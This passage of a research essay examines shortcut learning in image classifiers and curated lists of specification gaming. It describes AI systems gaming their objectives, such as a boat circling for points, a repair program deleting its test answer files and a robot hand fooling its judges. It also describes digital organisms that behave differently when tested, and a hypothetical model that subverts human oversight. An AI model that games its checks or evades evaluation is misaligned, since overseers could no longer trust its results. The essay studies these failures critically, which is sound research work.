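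Both 2026 papers relied on correlations that the researchers had arranged themselves. They probably had to, because researchers can't measure how many shortcuts a method misses unless they know which ones are there. This is the best argument for staged demonstrations, although the detection rates apply to the kinds of shortcut that researchers think of planting.

### How the experiment turned into an accident

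The husky experiment, unlike the tank story, has a published first-hand source, but people still misreport it. They most often leave out that Ribeiro and colleagues set up the mistake on purpose. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes an early example from June 2017, in which Evgeniy Nikolaychuk describes a network that learned to look at snow and grass and adds, "Obviously, the network learned incorrectly," although it had learned what the researchers intended. Branwen noticed the similarity to the tank story and joked that in 25 years students might hear about ecologists who had once trained a network to count wolves.

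The researchers may have encouraged this themselves. Singh's slides for *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions* show the classifier's answers with the comment "Only 1 mistake!", and the line "We've built a great snow detector" appears only later. The classifier gets two of the ten photographs in the paper wrong, though the slides may have used a different selection. This order works well in a talk because it puts the audience in the same position as the 27 subjects, but it also makes the result sound like a surprise to the people who built the classifier.

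UC Irvine's *Husky or wolf?* (2017), a report on a talk Singh gave that July, gives that impression. According to the report, one of Singh's students took a few hours to make a classifier that "seemed to work—at first". It doesn't mention that the student meant the classifier to fail.

Scholarly retellings have the same problem. *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022) presents the case as a typical example of "undesired algorithmic bias" and refers to the network's "reasonable accuracy". The original paper gives no accuracy for the 60 extra photographs. Readers can work out only one figure, eight out of ten, for a set of photographs the researchers assembled for the experiment.

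*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) told participants in a study that most of the training images of wolves "happened to include snowy scenes". In fact, all of them did, by design. The participants' task was to find misleading correlations in image classifiers, so the example may have led them to believe that this was a well-documented case of such a correlation arising by accident.

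Other writers describe the result as broader than it was. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the experiment shows that "current deep neural networks" distinguish wolves from huskies mainly by snow. The experiment used one logistic regression and 20 photographs. Adebayo and colleagues, who study this problem, describe it as "an Inception-V3 model's reliance on the snow background". Inception only supplied the features, and Ribeiro and colleagues cite its original version, not the third. Ribeiro and colleagues are partly responsible for the confusion because they call their own classifier a neural network at one point.

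A few retellings put the huskies in the snow instead of the wolves. Grassal (2018), in the student seminar report *Interpreting Machine Learning Models via Local Linear Approximations*, describes huskies with snowy backgrounds in the training, validation and test sets, and a classifier with "perfect summary statistics". The 2016 paper describes no such validation set and no perfect score. Grassal does seem to understand that the accident is hypothetical. In Aveni's *Chihuahua or Muffin?*, a company blog post, the model learns that "snow = husky" and its makers discover this only when they look more closely. The post also dates the 2016 paper to 2017.

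The swap is easy to understand, because people associate huskies with sleds and snow. It doesn't change the lesson, just as it matters little whether the tanks were in sunshine or under cloud. But it suggests that the writer was working from memory or from another retelling.

Describing the experiment as an accident is a more serious error, because it changes what the example is evidence for. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) states that misleading correlations are "common across popular datasets and tasks", and then lists the wolf and the snow among its popular examples. The claim may well be true, and the paper cites other work for it. But the wolf example doesn't support it, because the experiment used 20 photographs that three researchers selected to mislead a classifier, not a popular dataset.

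Anyone can correct these mistakes by reading the original description, which is about a page long. The people who repeated the experiment got the important part right. Colin and colleagues write that the original researchers trained their classifier on a biased dataset, and van Busschbach writes that every picture of a wolf was "specifically chosen with snow visible".

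## Accidental shortcuts reported by the people who found them

The wolf classifier relied on snow because its makers wanted it to. To show that this also happens by accident, we need reports from researchers who were trying to build a working system. A good report describes the data, identifies the shortcut, explains how the researchers confirmed it and measures how much worse the system does on data from another source. Few reports do all of this, and the one most like the tank story includes no measurement.

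### Bubbles and copyright tags

Tom Dietterich's team at Oregon State University wanted a program that could identify insects. They had specimens from 54 classes, stored in vials in boxes sorted by class. Student workers photographed the insects in alcohol, one box at a time, and different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The program did surprisingly well. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a program's output, showed that the program was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. In the account that *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes, Dietterich calls this "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

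The bubbles could reveal the class of a specimen, just as the clouds could reveal whether a photograph contained a tank. Each class was photographed on a separate day, so anything that changed from day to day could identify the class, and testing on held-out photographs from the same boxes would not have exposed the problem. Dietterich advises always randomizing, even if you don't know what you are controlling for. If the students had shuffled the vials first, every class would have had a similar mix of bubbles, and any unnoticed changes in the lighting or the camera would also have been spread across the classes.

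Oregon State University's *Insect Identification for Environmental Monitoring and Ecological Science* supports the background to this account. It describes an apparatus that pumps specimens through alcohol into a microscope's field of view, and a photographic database of 50 kinds of mayfly, stonefly and caddisfly, but it doesn't mention bubbles. The failure with microscope slides that Dietterich described to Taylor and colleagues is probably the same incident. So we have an account from the person responsible and good evidence that the project existed, but no figure for the classifier's accuracy on the original photographs or on better ones.

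Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) found the next shortcut in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, they compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarizes the statistics of many small patches of an image. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. Average precision reaches 100% if a program ranks every horse photograph above all the others.

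To see what each program was using, they applied layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from a program's output and works backwards, dividing it among the inputs to each layer until every pixel has a share:

f(x) = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ.

Here f(x) is the output for image x, and Rₚ is the share of that output assigned to pixel p. The pixels with large shares were on the horse for the neural network, but on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner for the Fisher vector classifier.

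Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, confirmed this by editing photographs. When they erased the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labeled it "horse". Similar tags appeared in about 20% of the horse photographs, and nobody had reported them in almost a decade.

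The tag appeared in only one photograph out of five, so it can't by itself explain a score of 80%. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the explanations by similarity and found that the classifier detected horses in several ways. It used the tag in some photographs, hurdles and other show-jumping scenery in others, and sometimes the horse and rider. It relied on context for other objects too, detecting boats mainly by the water below them, and it labeled a shipwreck on dry land an airplane. Real classifiers can mix shortcuts with the intended feature, unlike the network in the tank story, which relied only on the weather.

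Lapuschkin and colleagues expected the classifier to do badly on horses in the real world. Their edited photographs are strong evidence that it was using the tags, but they don't measure how much accuracy it would lose on a collection without them.

### X-rays from other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did measure the loss. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai to detect pneumonia, then tested it on new X-rays from both sources and on the Indiana X-rays.

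AUC is the chance that a program gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The likely shortcut was the hospital where the X-ray was taken. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. By these figures, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the joint test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A program that ignored the patient's lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, (0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86, counting ties as half. Zech and colleagues tested this ranking and got 0.861.

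They trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right about more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network could also identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

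This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network was using the hospital to make its predictions, so Zech and colleagues tested this. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals, and trained a network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
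|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was uncorrelated with the diagnosis, the network did about equally well in both tests. The stronger the correlation, the better the network did at the hospitals it was trained on, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. Because the researchers changed very little besides the correlation, this is better evidence of cause than a drop in accuracy alone.

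The size of the loss is less certain, because the Indiana X-rays included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Combining the two hospitals mostly made the original test score misleading. It probably didn't make the network worse for Indiana's patients, since networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone scored 0.725 and 0.756 there. The joint network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's, because knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank patients who are all in the same one.

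Early COVID-19 research came even closer to the conditions in the tank story. In 2020 several teams announced networks that could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, cite six papers whose training data had positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis perfectly, as the weather predicted the tanks in the story.

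DeGrave and colleagues built a similar dataset and trained their own networks on it. They drew the positive images from a collection of 408, mostly taken from scientific publications, and the negative images from 112,120 NIH X-rays. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, which they had expected to be safer because the positive and negative images came from the same region. Those networks also did well on familiar data and badly on other data.

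Saliency maps pointed to the left and right markers and to the position of the patient's shoulders. To test the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive X-ray and a negative one. The network's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative patient, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive patient, dividing the odds by about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of them had a larger effect.

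They also tested other explanations for the loss. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did the original kind of network when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the X-ray. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues separately found that COVID-19 networks were accurate on sources they had trained on but performed poorly on new ones.

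DeGrave and colleagues were auditing a mistake other teams had made in how they put their data together. A news item from their department, Allen School (2021), says they examined several recently proposed models, which could suggest that they tested the published systems. Their 2020 preprint describes networks that they trained in the same manner, so the loss they measured is for a deliberate copy of the earlier teams' mistake.

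### The ruler in the skin-cancer photograph

A well-known story about skin cancer is harder to classify, because the suspicious feature, a ruler in the photograph, may be useful. In 2017 Esteva and colleagues published a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a press report in which Novoa, a member of the team, discusses a problem with rulers. Dermatologists tend to measure a lesion only if it worries them, so photographs with rulers were more often of cancers, and the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler beside it.

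The ruler story is better sourced than the tank story because it comes from a named researcher. But according to Branwen, the team's paper doesn't mention the problem, and it is unclear how they detected it or whether they fixed it. The press account includes no test with the ruler removed and no measured loss in performance.

Branwen also doubts there would be a loss, since dermatologists are unlikely to stop measuring lesions that worry them. The same doubt applies to a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues, who found that purple ink around a lesion made a commercial classifier more likely to call it malignant. Doctors use the ink to mark suspicious lesions, so it may be a real sign of their concern.

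Whether the ruler is a shortcut depends on who uses the classifier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the photographs of cancers and 20% of the others contain a ruler. Seeing a ruler then triples the odds of cancer, which helps a clinic decide which of its doctors' photographs to examine first. It doesn't help a dermatologist who wants a second opinion, since the ruler is there only because she was already worried. Relying on the ruler could be dangerous for someone photographing a mole at home, because the photograph would have no ruler and the classifier would therefore halve the odds of cancer (0.4 / 0.8).

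Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. A network that detected tubes might do well at every hospital that tested it on old X-rays, but miss untreated patients in an emergency department. A test on outside data is therefore convincing only if the data resemble the cases where people will rely on the network.

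### Could it happen to a modern network?

Branwen accepts that shortcuts are real but argues that the tank story exaggerates them. The argument is mainly about the image networks of 2017. Branwen distinguishes the literal failure, in which a network learns average brightness, from the broader possibility that biased data could make a network useless in practice, and considers the literal failure highly unlikely, for several technical reasons, if engineers follow the usual steps.

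Engineers often normalize the brightness of an image before a network receives it. If m is the average value of the pixels and s is their standard deviation, each pixel value x becomes

x′ = (x − m) / s.

If m is the average of the individual picture, brightening the whole picture raises x and m by the same amount and leaves x′ unchanged. This removes the brightness cue in Minsky's version of the tank story. Engineers also commonly subtract one average for the whole dataset, which leaves dark pictures darker than bright ones.

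Normalization doesn't remove bubbles, copyright tags or metal tokens, and it can't remove every difference in how machines record images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast could both serve as shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Dividing by s can correct a simple difference in contrast, but not one in sharpness.

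Data augmentation means training on altered copies of each picture, such as cropped, flipped or brightened ones, so that the network learns to disregard those changes. It works for the changes that engineers think of making. Cropping would sometimes remove a copyright tag, but it would not have stopped Zech's network from identifying the hospital, which it could do from most parts of the picture.

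Preparing images can even create a shortcut. The neural network that ignored the copyright tag needed square images, so the researchers padded the others by repeating their border pixels. In pictures of airplanes this padding was usually plain blue, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the network had learned to use it to recognize airplanes. Changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output.

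Branwen also points out that convolutional networks are biased towards edges and shapes rather than overall brightness, which is a good reason to doubt that a network would simply measure the light. But tags, tokens and bubbles have edges and shapes, so the same bias would probably make them easier to learn.

The argument from pretraining is better. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on a large and varied collection, such as ImageNet's more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories. A trick that works for one category rarely works for the others, so the network has to learn more general features. The horse case fits this account, since the network that didn't rely on the tag had been pretrained on ImageNet, whose categories include zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses). But the Fisher vector classifier differed from the network in its whole design as well as its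 training, so pretraining may not be the reason for the different results.

Pretraining on ImageNet did not prevent Zech's network or the main network in DeGrave's study from learning shortcuts. A likely explanation is that ImageNet teaches a network about things like horses but not about pneumonia. If the disease is hard to see and the marker is easy to see, general knowledge of edges and shapes may help the network more with the marker. Branwen's list of real cases includes another pretrained network, from a 2017 competition to identify fish. It solved the problem almost at once, then failed on the organizers' validation photographs because it had learned to identify the species from the boat in the picture.

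Finally, Branwen expects visual diagnostics to reveal a shortcut before anyone uses the system. A heatmap of a tank detector should highlight the tank. Diagnostics exposed the bubbles and the copyright tag, and DeGrave and colleagues used them to find clues, which they tested by swapping markers. But the people who looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes in the PASCAL benchmark missed the padding around the airplanes, which was found only when an automated method grouped similar heatmaps.

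Zech and colleagues had a similar experience at Mount Sinai, where a network could distinguish emergency patients from ward patients with 100% accuracy. They worked out why only after looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colors. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a network built for one hospital could have used the scanner as a shortcut to predict pneumonia.

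Branwen is therefore probably right that a standard network would not learn to rely on average brightness and then reach the army without anyone noticing the flaw. Most of the reasons for thinking so depend on someone anticipating the irrelevant feature or recognizing it in a picture, so they are much weaker for other shortcuts.

### How much is lost, and how often

The evidence supports Branwen better on how much performance the networks lose. In the tank story, the network falls to chance. Branwen cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, in which a program trained to recognize cars in ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% when tested on cars from PASCAL. None of the programs they tested across datasets fell close to zero. Zech's network lost about a quarter of its margin over guessing ((0.931 − 0.815) / (0.931 − 0.5) = 0.27), and DeGrave's lost half its performance. These are serious losses for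 a medical test, but both networks could still rank new patients to some extent.

That remaining ability may not all be medical knowledge. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and the direction the X-rays passed through the body, at unfamiliar hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is related to COVID-19 at both kinds of hospital, a network can use it and still pass the outside test. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. The drop on outside data measures only the shortcuts that stop working there, so it can understate how much a network relies on shortcuts.

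These reports show that capable researchers make this mistake with real data, and the X-ray studies measured how much it hurt performance. But we can't work out how often it happens from a collection of failures. DeGrave and colleagues chose the six papers because of how they had combined their data, and shortcuts that people never notice, or notice and don't publish, are missing. The copyright tag was in a popular benchmark for years before anyone reported it, so there are probably others like it, but we can't estimate how many from one late discovery.

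The cases are also getting old. The measurements date from 2015 to 2021, and all of them are for image classifiers trained to do one job. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the problem also occurs in anomaly detection, where a program looks for unusual examples. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review found so few clinically usable COVID-19 models a year into the pandemic. It adds that the problem isn't specific to certain kinds of model, and that more data doesn't necessarily solve it. The 2026 experiments on audio classifiers and on classifiers that combine images with text show that recent systems still learn misleading correlations, but researchers had planted those correlations.

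These examples don't show how much the largest vision and language models rely on shortcuts. Those models learn from far more varied data than a few hospitals can supply, so an accidental correlation in one dataset should matter less. But a correlation found across most of the internet would also appear in most test data, which is the situation DeGrave and colleagues warned about. A hospital that adapts a large model using scans from two clinics with very different rates of disease also recreates the conditions of Zech's experiment. It would still need scans from a third clinic to find out whether the model had learned to recognize the disease or which clinic a scan came from.

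## Curated lists of specification gaming

The X-ray networks, like the network in the tank story, learned the wrong thing from correct labels. But when writers on AI risk looked for documented cases to replace the story, they mostly collected a different kind of failure, in which a system scored well on a badly written objective. Their lists of these cases grew out of a forum discussion in which one person told the tank story and another asked whether it was true.

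### Where the lists came from

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford, started the discussion *Examples of AI's behaving badly* on LessWrong, probably in July 2015. He wanted past cases "to motivate thought on how AI's could misbehave". One was an algorithm that paused a game of Tetris so that it would never lose. Another was a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stay next to it and vibrate.

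One commenter contributed the tank story. Another remembered it from graduate school but had begun to wonder if it was an urban legend, and asked for a citation. Someone suggested that it came from Minsky's video but was less sure a week later. Nobody produced a source, and Armstrong's post does not include the story.

Branwen listed alternatives at the end of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* to give people something better to cite. The list covers badly specified rewards and similar surprises that Branwen had "found or recall[ed]", so Branwen does not present it as systematic. A few entries aren't about computers. For example, dolphins rewarded for clearing trash and dead seagulls out of their tank learned to make trash and hunt live seagulls.

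The most careful collection came from researchers in digital evolution, who write programs that make many variants of a design, score each one, and breed the next generation from those with the highest scores. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) worried that their field's best stories survived only by word of mouth, which is "prone to error and outright loss". They asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists. They call the result "fact-checked", and the main safeguard they describe is that the people who ran the experiments supplied the stories and became co-authors of the paper.

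Only about half of their stories are about specification gaming. In the others, evolution found a good solution nobody expected or produced something that resembled biology. *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions*, a list that AI Impacts published in 2018 and calls "highly incomplete", is similarly broad.

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, combined the existing lists into a public spreadsheet. She announced it in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, crediting Branwen, Alex Irpan and Catherine Olsson among others. She invited readers to submit more cases through a form, asking for behaviors that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Armstrong soon pointed readers to the spreadsheet in *The many ways AIs behave badly*, a post about the digital evolution paper. He stressed that current agents already behaved this way, whereas arguments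 about a future superintelligence were theoretical.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presented the collection to a wider audience on DeepMind's website. It explains the causes of the problem and does not add a separate list.

| List | What qualified | How readers can check a case | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's thread | Past examples of AI misbehaving | Links, and objections in the comments | 6 in the post, one of them from 2016 |
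| Branwen's list | Badly specified rewards and similar surprises | A link or a name for most entries | 28 entries, some with several cases |
| Digital evolution paper | First-hand accounts of surprising results | Co-authors include the people who ran the experiments | 32, chosen from 90 submissions |
| Krakovna's list | Clear hacks of a stated objective | A column for the original source | 30 in April 2018, about 60 in April 2020 |

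Krakovna puts submissions into a common format, tidies the summaries and decides whether they fit her definition. This took her about ten hours in total over the first couple of years. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an undated copy of her spreadsheet, has 62 entries, none dated later than 2021. The copy links to a separate list of goal misgeneralization cases that DeepMind (2022) publicized that October, so it probably dates from 2022 or later. If so, the list had hardly grown between 2020 and when the copy was made, though it may have grown after that. People were still linking to Krakovna's announcement in July 2026.

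### Three cases step by step

The best-known entry comes from Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI, who in 2016 described an agent that had learned to play the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the intended goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible, but the agent also received a reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent went in circles, repeatedly hitting the same blocks, and never finished the race.

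Suppose, for illustration, that each block is worth 10 points and a boat that completes the course hits 30 blocks, so it has 300 points when the race ends. A boat that circles through three reappearing blocks every five seconds gets 300 points in 50 seconds and can keep scoring.

The points for blocks were a form of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal that it would rarely reach by chance. Shaping can change which behavior is best, but Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it never does so if the extra reward for each move has the form

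F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after the move. Φ assigns a number to every situation, such as the fraction of the course completed, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts reward that comes one step later. If γ is 1, the extra rewards along any route add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, so a boat that circles back to where it began gains no extra reward overall. The points for green blocks didn't have this form, because they were never subtracted when the boat circled back.

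In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others, the designers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. They trained a second network to predict how people would judge the hand's behavior, and used its predictions as the reward instead of writing a formula for grasping. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be holding the object.

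The people who judged the hand saw only a camera image, and the reward was computed from that image alone. Any two situations that produced the same image therefore got the same reward, however well the reward model predicted people's judgments. A second camera might have helped, but more judgments from the same viewpoint would not have, just as more photographs from the same outings would not have helped the army. The hand is also a small but real example of the problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu later described with a hypothetical AI that tampers with cameras.

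The last case from Lehman and colleagues involves GenProg, a program that repairs other programs. It makes random changes to the faulty code, runs each variant through a set of tests, and breeds from the variants that pass the most. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg produced a version that passed by always outputting an empty list.

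An output is in order if no number in it is larger than the next. An empty list has no numbers to compare, so it passes every test. The researchers had not thought to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, presumably because a human programmer would not need to be told.

In another experiment, GenProg scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. Perfect scores suddenly appeared throughout the population, although the programs were still broken. One variant had deleted the files, and the test gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. Unlike the empty list, this exploit changed the test itself, so it raised the scores of all the variant's competitors too.

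### How well sourced the entries are

The lists' sources vary widely in how close they are to the events they describe. The sample below ranges from published research with a recording to comments that nobody can check.

| Case | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A robot arm flips a Lego brick instead of stacking it | Research paper and video | Paper with code or video |
| A simulated hand hovers in front of an object | Research paper and animation | Paper with code or video |
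| A boat circles for targets | OpenAI post and video | Author's own account, with video |
| A repair program deletes the files of correct answers | Paper by one of its developers | Author's own account |
| A search for stable carbon structures puts every atom at the same point | Account by a researcher on the project | Author's own account |
| A soccer robot vibrates against the ball | Paper that cites a personal communication | Second-hand |
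| A simulated robot hand throws a hammer at a nail | Irpan's account of a researcher's talk | Second-hand |
| A video game's AI makes "super weapons" | News report quoting the game's publisher | Second-hand |
| A robot vacuum cleaner learns to drive backwards | Tweet under a pseudonym | Unsupported online comment |
| An image classifier infers the labels from where files sit on a disk | Comment below an unrelated news story | Unsupported online comment |
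| A Mars mission planner kills most of the crew | A username, "iand675" | Unsupported online comment |

The Mars planner is the weakest entry in the sample. According to Branwen's summary, NASA software allocated food, water and electricity to maximize the crew's total days of survival, and the best plan was to kill two-thirds of the crew and keep the survivor alive for as long as possible. This appears to be the three-astronaut anecdote that the AI Incident Database displays under its entry for the tank story.

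The arithmetic doesn't quite work either. Suppose there are enough supplies to keep one person alive for 300 days. That is 300 person-days whether one person lives for 300 days or three people live for 100 days each. Killing two of them would therefore add no person-days, and it would reduce the total if some of the electricity heats a shared cabin. The story would make sense if the software had maximized the time until the last person died, or had some other constraint that the summary omits, but we can't check this without a paper or a named programmer.

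Irpan, who works on reinforcement learning, was much more open about the weakness of his sources. He told three stories he had heard from other researchers. In one, a simulated hand was supposed to hammer in a nail and was rewarded for how far the nail went in. It punched the nail with its own limbs instead. When the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan wrote that the stories were "all secondhand accounts" and that he had seen no video of them, though none sounded implausible to him. Branwen quotes this admission in full, although such caveats are often lost when stories are copied.

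A source that looks solid can also be second-hand. Krakovna's list attributes the soccer robot to a 1999 research paper, but Armstrong's post explains that the people who trained the robot had described it privately to Stuart Russell. A reader who sees only the citation would assume that the paper reports its own experiment. The story is still far better sourced than the tank story, because the chain is short and everyone in it is named.

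The super weapons come from *Elite Dangerous*, a space game whose computer-controlled ships began attacking players with impossible guns in 2016. The publisher blamed a networking fault that let the ships combine the properties of different weapons. A commenter on Armstrong's thread concluded that the AI had not learned anything. Games of this kind rarely use reinforcement learning, and players described the weapons as random and fairly rare, which would be odd if a system had discovered a winning trick. The commenter also found a post by one of the game's programmers explaining the bug. The copy of Krakovna's list still includes the case, with a summary that quotes the networking explanation.

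Retelling has changed details here too. Armstrong's post and Branwen's list both describe a simulated bicycle from a 1998 paper by Randlov and Alstrom. It received a reward for getting closer to a goal but no penalty for moving away. In Armstrong's version, it rode in tiny circles near the start. In Branwen's and Krakovna's, it circled around the goal. Armstrong's version fits the reward better, because a bicycle circling near the start gets closer to the goal on half of each lap and loses nothing on the other half, while one circling the goal at a constant distance never gets closer. Readers can check the paper to see which version is right, but they could never check the weather in the tank photographs.

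The creatures that Karl Sims evolved in a simulated world in 1994 show how much a good source helps. A commenter on the thread vaguely remembered that Sims had bred them for speed and that the winners grew very tall and fell over. Sims's paper mentions only that it can be necessary to prevent creatures from doing this. The story might have remained unverified, like the tank story, but the 2018 digital evolution paper, which Sims co-authored, confirms it. That paper explains that a creature's score was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and links to a video. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

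On the whole, the lists avoid the tank story's main fault. Krakovna's spreadsheet records the original source separately from the person who passed the case on, information that people lost when they retold the tank story. The copy leaves out the Mars planner and all three of Irpan's stories. It includes the vacuum cleaner, the disk and the super weapons, but these are 3 entries out of 62, and anyone who reads the source column can see how weak they are. People who quote an entry without its source could easily recreate the old problem.

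### A different fault from the tank network's

These cases are better sourced than the tank story, but they can't replace it in every argument. In the tank story, the army's labels were correct, and more varied photographs could have fixed the network. The boat's reward was wrong, so even an agent that understood boat racing perfectly would still have gone in circles, because circling scored more. More varied courses would not have fixed this if the boat could still collect the same blocks repeatedly.

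The lists are therefore weak evidence that a system can pass its tests and still have learned an unintended concept, which is the claim Yudkowsky used the tank story to support. They are much better evidence of the other fault in his smiley-face scenario, a badly chosen objective.

At least one entry does have the tank network's fault. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that had to learn which objects were safe to eat. They changed which objects were safe every generation, so each network had to learn from the rewards and punishments it received. Some networks did very well with almost no internal connections, while ignoring most of what they could sense about the objects. Food and poison had always alternated, and these networks had learned to do the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward.

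The researchers in this case correctly rewarded what they wanted, which was eating food and avoiding poison. The fault was in the data, where the order of the objects revealed which were food, just as the clouds in the tank story revealed which photos contained tanks. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless file the case under badly specified objectives, and Krakovna's list includes it too. The researchers fixed the problem by randomizing the order, as Dietterich recommended after his students photographed insects one box at a time. The case could serve as a documented replacement for the tank story, since it has a published paper and three named authors, all of whom helped to write the digital evolution paper.

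Another entry is closer to what worried the writers on existential risk, because the systems behaved differently when tested. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test but copied themselves quickly outside it.

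Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors. The organisms didn't need to understand that they were being tested, because the test removed the fast copiers it could detect and left the rest to reproduce.

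Branwen considers a wrong objective worse than a wrong concept, mainly because the harm from a wrong objective grows as algorithms improve, sometimes abruptly, while a flaw elsewhere in a learning system usually only slows training or worsens the result. Krakovna and colleagues similarly argue that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so the weaker one may come closer to what its designer wanted.

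In some of the cases, the exploit scored so much higher than the intended behavior that any search thorough enough to find it would choose it. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Most of them did jump, but a few scored highly by being tall, motionless towers. He then scored them by how high the block that started closest to the ground rose. Some very tall creatures, each a heavy head on a long pole, beat the earlier jumps almost tenfold by toppling head first so that the foot of the pole swung into the air. In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, an evolved player found a previously unknown bug that raised the best score from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

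Krcah's second attempt also supports Branwen's point about hindsight. Each loophole looks obvious once found, and people who hear about a single case tend to reply that the designer should have closed that loophole. Krakovna has found that this reply is harder to sustain against a list of 50 cases. A list is fair evidence here because the argument depends on how varied the loopholes are, not how often they occur.

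Branwen is less convincing about the other side of the comparison. A wrong concept seems fairly harmless in the tank story because the network only labels pictures. In an agent that learns what to pursue, the same problem is called goal misgeneralization. A wrong concept can become a wrong goal, and the agent may be very good at reaching it. DeepMind's 2022 article compares two possible models that behave identically in training, one with the intended goal and one that would try to subvert human oversight. Rewarding only the intended behavior can't determine which one training produces.

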